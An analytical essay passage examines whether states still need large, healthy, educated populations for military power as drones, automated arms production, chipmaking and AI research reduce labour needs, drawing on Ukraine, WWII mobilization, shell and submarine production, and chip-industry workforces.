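*Ghost in the Machine* also argues that killing people will remain the aim of war, because destroying equipment has rarely forced an enemy to accept terms. If there are fewer soldiers to attack, the enemy may target drone operators, factory workers and engineers instead. In 2024, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to murder the head of a German arms manufacturer. Automated wars could be terrible for civilians, but this does not show that a healthy, educated population would make its state stronger. If robots did the fighting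 and the bombing of cities decided when the war ended, a large population might be mostly a vulnerability.

Soldiers can do practical work that machines cannot, such as searching a cellar, guarding prisoners and talking to the residents of a captured town. Although the Third Army Corps used robots in Operation Vivaldi, its autumn offensive, Tucha describes troops retaking 176 square kilometres and capturing at least 250 Russians. Soldiers can also clear a jammed gun or free a stuck vehicle in minutes, while a broken robot may stay out of action until someone can safely reach it.

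Machines also depend on communications. Ukrainian ground robots rely heavily on Starlink, satellite internet that is harder to jam than ordinary radio. Ukraine gained an advantage in February 2026, when Starlink cut off the Russian military's use of the service. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that this advantage may not last, and Noone reports that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block Starlink. If Russia and China succeed, robots that need constant human control could become useless along whole stretches of the front.

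Later machines may overcome these limits. Tollast expects that Ukraine will "probably crack the problem at scale" and make ground robots autonomous, which would end their dependence on Starlink. Noone adds that this may take time, because even the latest machine vision struggles with churned-up ground. Better sensors could help in fog, and robot arms could do some repairs. Searching, guarding, repairing and driving all seem to be tasks a machine could eventually learn.

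An automated army must still adapt as the enemy changes its weapons and tactics, and for now that requires skilled people. The Straits Times credits Ukraine's success partly to engineers, frontline operators and manufacturers who modify systems together, sometimes within days. AI could do more of this engineering, and perhaps eventually all of it. Until then, an army may need only a few thousand people to do this work. That gives a state a reason to train good engineers, but a much weaker reason to keep a whole generation fit and well schooled.

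### When would population size stop mattering?

Population size would stop mattering if an army needed so few people that a small country could provide them, even if the army were not entirely automated. Denmark, for example, has about six million inhabitants. On the assumptions in the table, keeping 10,000 drones in the air would take 90,000 people, or 1.5% of its population, which is close to the share that great powers mobilized for war in the eighteenth century. With one operator per ten drones, it would take 63,000 people, or about 1%. If support crews could also look after ten drones each, it would take 9,000, or 0.15%, a smaller share than Germany has in uniform in peacetime.

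At that point, Denmark could field as many drones as it could afford or build, and a rival with twenty times as many citizens would have no direct advantage in staffing its own.

For machines to replace soldiers, support crews would have to shrink as much as operator crews. The machines would have to work without a constant link to people, in fog and over broken ground, and take over searching and guarding as well as shooting. The country would also have to replace lost machines without a huge industrial workforce. As of late 2026, automatic guidance in the air is well advanced, but maintaining drones and holding ground still take many people.

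The army would also have to trust its machines not to fail all at once. A new kind of jamming or a hidden software fault could disable thousands of identical robots, so a cautious government would keep trained soldiers in reserve. Russia apparently had to fall back on people when it lost too many supply robots. Since most reservists can work in civilian jobs, such a reserve could be large and fairly cheap, and a country with more people could afford a larger one.

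## How much labour does it take to arm a country at war?

Armies that fight with drones and robots lose them quickly, so replacing soldiers with machines moves some of the work from the front to the factory. A government that needs fewer soldiers may still need many healthy, trained people to build weapons. The number depends on how much labour each weapon takes and how many weapons the war uses up.

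### War workers, 1939–1945

In the Second World War, the Allies had at least as many people in war industry as in uniform. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, estimated both as shares of the working population. War industry here means mainly armaments, shipbuilding, engineering, metalworking and chemicals.

| Country | War industry, 1939 or 1940 | War industry, 1943 | Armed forces, 1943 |
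|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.4% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Britain | 15.8% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Soviet Union | 8% | 31% | 23% |
| Germany | 14.1% | 14.2% | 23.4% |

These workers also had to eat, stay warm and get to work. Harrison estimates that Britain could keep up its war effort with about one arms worker for each soldier, plus two workers producing food, clothing and other necessities. Taking more men for the army would have left soldiers without weapons or arms workers without supplies, and in March 1941 Churchill limited the ground forces to two million. The Soviet Union drafted even skilled arms workers in the crises of 1941 and 1942, but had to restrict the practice by the end of 1942.

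A country's weapons output depended on how productive its workers were as well as how many it had. In 1943 the United States produced munitions worth $38 billion, compared with $14 billion in the Soviet Union and $13.5 billion in Germany, all valued at American prices. The Soviet Union had a larger share of its workforce in war industry, but American plants were far more productive. The United States also had spare workers and never had to order people into factory jobs. About 5.3 million Americans were still unemployed in the summer of 1940, according to Tassava.

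Women replaced many of the men who left for the armed forces. In Britain, 2.2 million more women had jobs in 1943 than in 1939, almost six times the growth of the working population as a whole. In the Soviet Union, women's share of wage and salary earners rose from under two-fifths in 1940 to more than half by 1945. Germany had less room to bring in more women, because they already made up 36% of its workforce before the war, a higher share than Britain reached at its wartime peak.

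By 1944 Germany had 7.5 million forced labourers, made up of prisoners of war and foreigners brought in by force. The Soviet Union also put millions of prisoners to work. A state can therefore depend heavily on workers and still treat them terribly. Its need for labour protects people best when they can leave, refuse to work, or do something few others can.

### Why each weapon took less work

The labour needed to make a product falls as a factory makes more of it. Engineers usually describe this with a learning curve, in which each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour per unit by the same percentage. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours and each doubling cuts the labour per aircraft by a fifth, the second takes 80,000 hours and the fourth 64,000. After ten doublings, the 1,024th takes about 10,700 hours.

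The *n*th unit takes *h* × *n*^(−*b*) hours, where *h* is the hours for the first unit and *b* is about 0.32 if each doubling of cumulative output saves a fifth. The hours never reach zero, and each further saving requires more production. A factory that has built 1,024 aircraft must build another 1,024 to save the next fifth. The workforce may also grow as the hours per aircraft fall. If monthly output doubles while the hours per aircraft fall by a fifth, the factory needs 60% more labour.

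The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of them in about four years. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and the last about 475,000 (Thompson 1997, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Calship built 336 Liberty ships, so the hours needed per ship fell by an average of about 14% each time the total number it had built doubled. Earlier research had found reductions of 12% to 24% per doubling at individual yards.

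But workers' experience may explain little of this. Calship started building ships before the yard was finished, so the first ones took unusually long. The first two construction plans accounted for only a third of the yard's eventual investment, and larger cranes and more welding equipment arrived later. Builders also saved some time by doing worse work, and more than a tenth of all Liberty ships developed fractures. In a draft, Thompson concluded that these causes left almost nothing for learning to explain. The published version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), is more cautious and says that estimates of learning change when they include the new investment data.

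Aircraft production also quickly became more efficient. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, American plants' monthly aircraft output grew by a factor of about 3.5, while hours worked and floor space grew by a factor of about 2.5, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023). Each aircraft therefore took nearly 30% less labour on average, even though aircraft were getting heavier.

A simple learning curve can mislead here because the government gave more orders to plants it expected to be productive. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in military strategy that were unrelated to any one plant's performance, such as a sudden need for bombers instead of trainers. A plant that received 1% more orders raised its output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year, and the gains were larger in plants already working close to capacity. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied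 a much wider set of military products in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* and attributed the fall in costs about equally to production experience and general technical progress.

Much of the improvement in output per worker did not require a more skilled workforce. At Boeing's Seattle plant, output per worker on the B-17 bomber rose by 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, although average skill fell. Experienced craftsmen had enlisted or become supervisors, and many of their replacements stayed only a year or two. Managers divided the work into smaller tasks and made sure parts arrived where and when workers needed them. Douglas Aircraft introduced three-dimensional drawings that people with little training could follow.

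The country therefore needed very good engineers and managers, and many people who could learn a simple job quickly. That is a stronger reason for broad basic schooling than for giving everybody an advanced education. AI could further weaken the case for education by guiding arms workers, as it might guide army mechanics, or by planning the production line.

### Keeping people at work

Governments and companies found that they needed more than a large enough workforce. By the end of 1941, the Soviet Union had rescued its arms factories from the German advance, but the rest of the economy was in chaos. Harrison writes that housing and food for workers, steel, coal and transport then became as high a priority as arms production.

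In the United States, Bell Aircraft had hundreds of houses built beside its bomber plant in Marietta, Georgia, opened a cafeteria and day care centres, and ran buses for workers who lived up to sixty miles away. The federal government paid for childcare across the country, and its centres looked after about 130,000 children at the programme's peak in 1944. The government also tried to freeze wages at their March 1942 level, but pay in the counties that made aircraft had risen by 20% by 1945.

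Employers offered these things partly because American workers could quit. About 4% of aircraft workers quit each month, and 6% were absent on an average day. At North American Aviation's Kansas City plant, absenteeism fell from 8.2% in early 1943 to 3.2% by 1945 after managers gave workers more days off and offered prizes for good attendance. Wartime records document what employers provided much better than its effect on output. In Kansas City, for instance, managers introduced the days off and the prizes together, so it is impossible to tell which of them reduced absenteeism.

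Most of this welfare spending was also narrow. A cafeteria or a nursery helps an aircraft plant within weeks, while a better primary school takes ten years or more. A government at war would choose the cafeteria and have little military reason to extend the benefit to people who did not work in the plant.

### Artillery shells since 2022

The war in Ukraine has tested how fast rich countries can increase arms production. The 155-millimetre artillery shell is a good test because it is simple and armies have used it for a century. The United States made about 14,500 a month when Russia invaded in February 2022 and 40,000 a month by June 2025, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Production was about 36,000 a month by March 2026, although the Army had planned to reach 100,000 by October 2025. The Army spent $4.5 billion on the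 shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver 2026).

The Pentagon's inspector general found that the main problem in producing 155mm shells was making their steel bodies. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the monthly figures for each plant.

| Plant | Planned shell bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
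| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

Scranton fell behind because it had trouble upgrading its equipment, and Mesquite because its new machines did not work, so machinery limited output at both plants. The plants' actual figures add up to about 46,000 shell bodies, more than the 36,000 finished shells, so a shortage of bodies may not fully explain March's output. But even if the other three plants met their plans, they would allow only 71,000 shells a month, so the Army cannot reach its goal without Mesquite or a replacement.

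If the metal plants caught up, explosives might be the next limit. Other factories fill the steel bodies with explosive, and two new ones in Arkansas and Kansas should eventually fill a combined 62,000 a month. An industry briefing from NDIA, an American defence association, lists TNT suppliers in Poland, Australia and India. At the briefing's assumed four propellant charges per shell, 100,000 shells a month would require 400,000 charges. Roaten reports in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* that when the Mesquite plant opened, an Army official was already warning about the time needed to start producing explosives and propellants.

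In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered about half of them by the deadline. At first, manufacturers hesitated to build new production lines without long contracts. Once they had the contracts, many could not get enough gunpowder. The EU then aimed for a capacity of two million shells a year by the end of 2025.

Labour was a smaller difficulty because a modern shell plant employs few people. When the German company Rheinmetall opened a plant in Unterlüß in August 2025, it expected about 500 workers to make 350,000 shells a year by 2027. At that rate, the American goal of 1.2 million shells a year would take about 1,700 people. If the plants' suppliers employed five times as many, the total would be around 10,000, in a country with some 170 million workers.

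Russia has made far more shells than Europe. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that it was producing about 250,000 a month, counting all its main calibres. It had kept old Soviet plants that it could restart, and the state could make them run day and night, so a shortage of orders or factory buildings held it back less than it did Europe.

Russia had fewer workers to spare. Unemployment fell below 3%, and President Putin said in February 2024 that the arms industry had added 520,000 jobs in a year and a half. The army was offering large bonuses to recruit from the same group of working-age men. Russia therefore faced something like Britain's problem in 1941, because men who enlisted were no longer available to work in arms factories.

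### Drones and the people who build them

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that about 200 young African women were working at Russia's Alabuga drone plant in Tatarstan, alongside Russian vocational students as young as 16. Some of the women said recruiters had led them to expect other work. If the plant can train such workers quickly, assembling drones probably requires little schooling, and a government can find the labour without improving the health or education of most of its citizens. Russia still had to import the electronics, so more workers alone would not have produced more drones.

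Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, according to RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, while Vision of Humanity puts its drone production at nearly 5 million. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who made them, because they work in hundreds of companies and small workshops. Ukrainian officials said in 2024 that the whole arms industry employed about 300,000 people, but many of those workers made other things.

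If a small drone takes five hours to assemble and test, 4 million drones would take roughly 11,000 people a year. If making the frames and some of the parts in Ukraine raised the total to twenty hours per drone, the country would need about 44,000 people. Even that is far fewer than the number of soldiers Ukraine has lost or cannot find.

Money and components have limited Ukraine's drone output more than labour has. In 2025 President Zelensky said the industry could make 8 million drones a year if somebody paid for them. According to RUSI, China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors. It has also tightened export controls on rare earths, the metals used in many of those magnets. A country with plenty of willing workers could therefore still be unable to make drones if another country withheld parts or materials.

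The United States has far more money than Ukraine, but by mid-2026 it had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone initiative. Even the full order would have equalled about two days of Ukrainian production. Manufacturers have little reason to build a factory for millions of drones if their only customer wants a few thousand.

### Submarines

American submarine yards are short of skilled workers. The US Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but since 2022 the yards have produced only a little over one a year. The Congressional Research Service blames the shortfall on a lack of workers at the yards and their suppliers, and on other supply problems. Many experienced workers have retired, and a new welder needs years of practice before working on a nuclear submarine's hull.

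Learning curves help less here because a yard builds so few boats. At two a year, a yard would take sixteen years to build 32 submarines, which is five doublings from the first boat, whereas building 4 million drones is almost 22 doublings from the first drone. A submarine yard also has fewer chances to find out which jobs a robot could do, and the jobs change as the design changes.

The United States has only a small civilian shipbuilding industry to recruit from. It built five oceangoing commercial ships in 2022, while China built 1,794, according to Noahpinion's *Why can't the US build ships*. The article also reports a US Navy estimate that China's shipbuilding capacity is 232 times as large as America's. Chinese merchant shipyards cannot necessarily build nuclear submarines, but they employ many more people who can cut, weld and fit out a hull than their American counterparts do.

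The military case for investing in skills is strongest in submarine building. A government that wants more submarines in 2040 has to start training welders and engineers well before then and make the work attractive enough to keep them. But it needs only tens of thousands of them, so the case extends only to good technical colleges and decent wages near the shipyards.

### Factory robots in 2026

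China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. China's total was higher than the rest of the world's combined, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*. But its factories had only 166 robots for every 10,000 workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea and 818 in Singapore. China is therefore building many automated lines while still employing an enormous manufacturing workforce. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that China also imports some important robot parts, including high-performance chips, torque sensors and precision gears called harmonic drives.

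CSIS notes that factories have mostly used robots where the work is repetitive, the surroundings are predictable and the volume is large enough to pay for the equipment. Factories making cars, electronics and small drones meet these conditions. Arms plants often don't, because governments order a lot during a war and very little afterwards.

*Pathfinding Innovation for Legacy Munitions*, a presentation by the Pentagon's Joint Production Accelerator Cell based on 18 interviews with researchers and experts, describes where American munitions makers are trying robots. Its examples include robots that weigh explosive powder and move rocket motor cases, which would also keep people away from dangerous materials. It lists many obstacles, including that each change to a munition needs expensive testing, that companies cannot count on future orders, and that new equipment can make labour shortages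 worse because it requires people with specialized knowledge. A plant that needs fewer workers after automating may still be unable to hire the technicians it needs.

The Mesquite shell plant shows how badly automation can go wrong. The Army said the plant's production lines had "high levels of automation", according to Shephard Media's *New US Army artillery factory boosts 155mm munitions production*. Robot arms moved steel blocks, heated to about 980°C, in and out of a press. Former workers told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that the arms got covered in oil and caught fire, hit other machines and dropped steel on the floor. The presses meant to shape the shells worked only if workers kept hitting them with sledgehammers.

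The plant had plenty of workers, but many had nothing to do, and supervisors removed the chairs after some workers fell asleep. General Dynamics, which runs the plant, says ProPublica's account "fundamentally mischaracterizes" what happened. But the company is now replacing most of the new equipment with traditional machines. Once those are running, the Army expects the plant to make 20,000 shell bodies a month. The Army says the project has cost $533 million.

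This failure is evidence against buying a new process in a hurry, more than against robots in general. The Turkish supplier had designed the line for an older shell made of different steel, and the Army didn't ask for proof that the line could make the new one. A proven line with as many robots might have worked well. But governments are in a hurry in wartime, and a traditional plant has the advantage that people already know how to run it.

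### Power through AI and robotics

The RUSI commentary makes the strongest claim for automated production. In it, Andreas Urbanski argues that if machines do most of the fighting, military power will be the ability to combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million, and that China is ahead. Urbanski, a guest contributor, has worked on AI partnerships at Google Cloud and on military hardware at Airbus. Urbanski therefore knows both businesses directly, but people who have sold technology may also expect too much from it.

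Urbanski's evidence on production is good. Besides installing the most industrial robots, Chinese companies had close to 90% of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025, and the parts for Western robots cost nearly three times as much. Factories that make electric cars use many of the same batteries, sensors and motors as factories for military robots, so civilian industry gives China reserve capacity for making arms. Harrison, in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, similarly argues that the Soviet Union made more weapons than Germany because of mass production.

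The commentary's boldest claim is that Chinese civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year. This is hard to believe, because it would be about 250 times what Ukraine built in 2025, and each drone would need explosives, a battery and somebody to launch it. Urbanski also acknowledges that AI robots still fail at nine out of ten everyday tasks and that China has not fought a war since 1979.

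Citizens may still matter even if Urbanski is right about power. The commentary recommends that Europe use the skills of its car industry to build military robots, which assumes that a country needs people with those skills. Urbanski also expects China's workforce to shrink by at least a quarter by 2050. Robots could let China produce more with fewer workers, but each remaining worker would then matter more to its arms industry, at least until robots could do the whole job.

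### Fewer workers or none

Suppose a weapon takes 100 hours of human labour, divided equally among five steps. If robots do all the work in four of the steps, the weapon takes 20 hours of human labour. The same workforce can then make five times as many, or a fifth of the workforce can make the same number. But the country still cannot make any without people who can do the fifth step. More generally, if people must do a share *s* of the original work, automating the rest multiplies output per worker by at most 1/*s*. If people must still do 5% of the work, the limit is twenty times.

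A supply chain is only as automated as its least automated necessary step. Robots might assemble a drone without help, but the drone still needs magnets, explosives and chips, and chip factories depend on highly trained engineers. Somebody also has to repair the robots. When war comes, a government can move people into jobs that take a week to learn. But if a job takes five years to learn, as submarine welding does, the number of people who already have the skill limits production for most of the war.

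A state can avoid a difficult manufacturing step by buying the part from abroad, but then it depends on foreign workers and a foreign government's permission. It can also stockpile parts before the war, which works until they run out. Or engineers can redesign the weapon to remove the step, for example by replacing a welded frame with a single moulding. AI that is good at design could make such redesigns much more common, and this may reduce the need for workers sooner than building a robot that can weld like an expert.

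A large reduction in the number of workers needed per weapon would change what a government wants from its population. When Britain had nearly a quarter of its workforce in war industry, almost any healthy adult was a potential arms worker. If a future war took one worker in fifty, the government could be as selective about arms workers as a small army is about recruits, and could likewise have less interest in everyone else's health and schooling. That could happen long before any factory ran without people, unless weapons became so cheap that governments bought many more of them.

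## Do chips and AI research still depend on a nation's people?

Robots that fight or build weapons run on advanced chips and AI models, so a state that automates its army and arms plants still relies on the people who make those chips and models. Their work requires rare skills that take years to learn. If citizens' education keeps any military value after machines have replaced riflemen and welders, it will most likely be in chipmaking and AI research.

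### Who makes chips and models

An AI chip starts at a design firm such as Nvidia, where engineers use specialized software to arrange tens of billions of transistors. A chip plant, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines add or remove material to match the pattern. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months. An error in one step can ruin the chips, so fabs need engineers who can find the cause. AI laboratories then train their models on many thousands of these chips.

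The leading companies at each stage employ few people compared with the arms industries of the Second World War. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025. ASML had the equivalent of more than 44,000 full-time staff, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employed twice as many people as Anthropic, the three laboratories would have about 26,500 employees in total. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 when its models came close to the best American ones in January 2025.

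TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and Anthropic together employ about 176,000 people, a number equal to roughly 0.1% of the US workforce. This count excludes memory manufacturers and ASML's 5,100 suppliers, among others. But even a supply chain ten times as large would employ fewer than two million people, spread over many countries.

Chip plants need a broad skilled workforce as well as a few brilliant scientists. About half of TSMC's employees have a master's degree and only 3.6% have a doctorate. More than a quarter are technicians, and about a sixth of all employees have no bachelor's degree. The company expects 70% of employees' development to come from experience at work, 20% from feedback and 10% from courses. Between 2013 and 2025 it registered 656,387 trade secrets. Many are presumably small improvements that employees discovered on the job and that no university teaches.

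Adding staff doesn't always help. ASML (2026) announced in January that it planned to cut about 1,700 jobs, mainly in leadership, while adding some in engineering. Its engineers had complained that slow procedures kept them from doing engineering.

### Shortages in Arizona and Taiwan

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, projected in 2023 that American chip companies would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. Technicians made up 39% of the expected shortage, and people with a master's degree or doctorate made up about a quarter.

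Since then, some of the expected demand has not appeared. Intel planned to cut its core workforce from 99,500 at the end of 2024 to about 75,000 a year later, and has postponed its first Ohio fab until at least 2030. A country can therefore train more chip engineers than its companies hire, even after its industry has warned of a shortage.

TSMC planned to start production in Arizona in 2024, but in 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install its equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan, over the objections of local construction unions, and the plant started volume production in late 2024. About half of the plant's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, and the head of TSMC's American business said it was producing a slightly higher share of usable chips than comparable plants in Taiwan. Skills that took decades to build in Taiwan had moved to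 Arizona in about four years, but only because TSMC chose to send its own people.

Taiwan could run short of engineers and technicians. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026* (2026) reports that the company offers new engineers with a master's degree an average of about $69,000 a year. Taiwan had about 135,000 births in 2024. If TSMC still wanted 8,000 people a year when those children finish university, and hired them all in Taiwan, it would need about one in seventeen of them. In June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, called the low birth rate a long-term worry and said he feared a shortage of engineers and technicians.

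At that scale, a chip industry gives a small country a good reason to educate nearly everyone. TSMC has helped set up semiconductor programmes at 19 universities, with more than 19,000 students. These programmes can admit only people who have already learned physics and mathematics in ordinary schools. But TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* reports that the company is also responding to its shortage of workers by turning to robots and AI.

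### China's engineers and missing chips

China does not yet have enough computing power, although it has plenty of engineers and electricity. In 2021 CSET projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering, nearly twice the American total. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) argues that China's expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap in AI.

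Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, then estimated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use. Using this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and together they have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000.

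Even so, the United States is far ahead. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much computing capacity as the Horinger site. Slow construction does not explain the gap, since workers started clearing the Horinger site in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

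The same gap exists at the national level. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same ratio for 2026 and forecasts about a fiftieth for 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates an American advantage of 21 to 49 times in computing power produced in 2026, if no chips reach China through exports or smuggling.

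Export controls explain much of China's lag in AI chips. ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Software is a problem too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software that runs on Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

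In a sense these are still shortages of people, since engineers at ASML and its suppliers spent decades developing its machines. But those engineers were mostly not Chinese citizens, and schooling more Chinese children would not replace their work by 2028, though it might by 2040. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. A country cut off from foreign equipment needs good engineers to catch up, and even with them the process is slow.

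### Finding one person in 50,000

The best researchers may be so rare that a state has to search its whole population for them. Suppose one person in 50,000 has the talent to make a major contribution to chips or AI, and only schooling reveals it. A country of 100 million people that schools everyone finds 2,000 of them. If it schools only a tenth of its people, chosen by birth, it finds 200, a tenth as many as a rival of the same size that schools everyone.

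This is a real advantage, but universal schooling is an expensive way to get it. The country has to school another 50,000 people to find one more such person. At $5,000 a year for twelve years, each pupil costs $60,000, so finding that person costs $3 billion. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that Anthropic spends about $107,000 a month on each employee. Over a thirty-year career that would be about $39 million, a rough guide to what an employer thinks such people are worth. A state might value a decisive weapons designer far more highly, but to justify the expense it would have to value each of the 1,800 extra people at nearly eighty times that amount.

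A narrow, selective school system could find the same people for less. If a test cost $100 per child and every child with the talent scored in the top 1%, the state could test all children and give a full education only to that 1%.

| Method | Cost per additional person found |
|---|---|
| Twelve years of school for everyone | $3 billion |
| Four years for everyone, then a test and eight more years for the top 1% | about $1 billion |
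| A test for everyone, then twelve years for the top 1% | $35 million |

The cheapest method works only if a test can identify talent in children who have never been to school. If children must learn to read and count before taking the test, the state must pay for several years of school for everyone, and the saving falls from 99% to about two-thirds. The state would still have little reason to keep most children in school after age ten.

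Research on children offers evidence both for and against relying on early tests to find talent. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano found in 2016 that the share of disadvantaged children in a large Florida school district's gifted programme more than doubled when the district started testing all second-graders, instead of relying on parents and teachers to suggest candidates. A cheap test had found children whom the schools were overlooking. But Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues reported in 2019 that American children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in third-grade mathematics scores explained less than a third of that gap. Growing up around inventors seemed to matter as well, so a state that tested children at eight and then ignored everyone below the cut-off would lose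 many future inventors.

The calculation is different for common skills. If one child in twenty could become a competent chip engineer, the country would need to school only twenty more children to gain one, at a total cost of $1.2 million. An engineer on TSMC's starting salary would earn about $2.8 million over forty years. Taiwan's need for thousands of good engineers is therefore a much stronger reason for universal schooling than the search for a few exceptional researchers.

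### Hiring talent from abroad

A state can also recruit talent that another country paid to find. MacroPolo, an American research group, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of those working in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The place of a first degree is only a proxy for birthplace, but these figures suggest that more than half of America's best AI researchers grew up elsewhere.

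Chip companies recruit abroad as well. In 2024 about 40% of ASML's employees in the Netherlands were foreign. The Dutch government feared that the company would expand elsewhere, so it promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and technical education in the region around Eindhoven. Keeping ASML gave the government a reason to spend on the people of that region, but no particular reason to improve schools in the rest of the country.

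The United States has recently made it harder to hire skilled workers from abroad. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker is outside the country. The government later said that foreign students already in the United States could usually switch to the visa without paying. The fee is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a month, but more than a year's salary for an engineer at a chip factory that pays what TSMC pays in Taiwan. It is therefore a much greater obstacle for chip manufacturers than for AI laboratories.

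China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers in October 2025, but its laboratories depend less on foreign training. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

Relying on foreign talent is risky in a war. A rival can recall its citizens, forbid its engineers to leave, or persuade some of them to spy, and a government may stop trusting immigrants from an enemy country even if they are loyal. A large state that expects a long conflict thus has some reason to train its own citizens. A small or poor state may have less reason, because many of the talented people its schools discover will move to California. Unless it has its own chip or AI industry, it pays to find these people and another country's military benefits.

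### How long will the work need people?

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours worked by the company's employees with those worked by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little guidance. By August 2026, agents that employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research department the ratio was nineteen to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Code changes per engineer had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level.

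The agents probably replace less research than these numbers suggest. Fifty small changes to a program may be worth less than one good idea, and the Korean summary reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Those with agents wrote much more code, and engineers later deleted or reversed it no more often than code written by people. But the engineers who adopted agents first may already have differed from the others. Anthropic also had something to gain from impressive results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays outside researchers' doubts about the motives behind the study and its framing, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

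Anthropic's headcount roughly tripled in a year, and its number of technical jobs kept growing, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Yet about a third of its machine-learning managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have, and junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. The industry may later lack experienced researchers because it trained too few beginners, unless AI improves fast enough to make them unnecessary.

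AI agents have also become much better at other kinds of computer work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as designing a building or animating a video, at least as well as a professional. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index does not directly measure AI research, because freelance projects come with clear instructions and researchers often have to decide which problem is worth solving. But a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months makes it risky to assume that any job done entirely on a computer will need many people for another twenty years.

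Chip design is mostly work of that kind, and so is much of the analysis that engineers do when a fab produces faulty chips. Running the fab is different because, although robots already carry the wafers, people install and repair the machines. They rely partly on manual skill and partly on secret company records, which an AI system cannot learn from unless the company shares them. An AI system also cannot test many process changes quickly, because each test needs real wafers and the full process takes about three months. Better simulations could reduce the number of tests, and AI that is good at engineering could also design better repair robots, so fabs may not need people for this work for long either.

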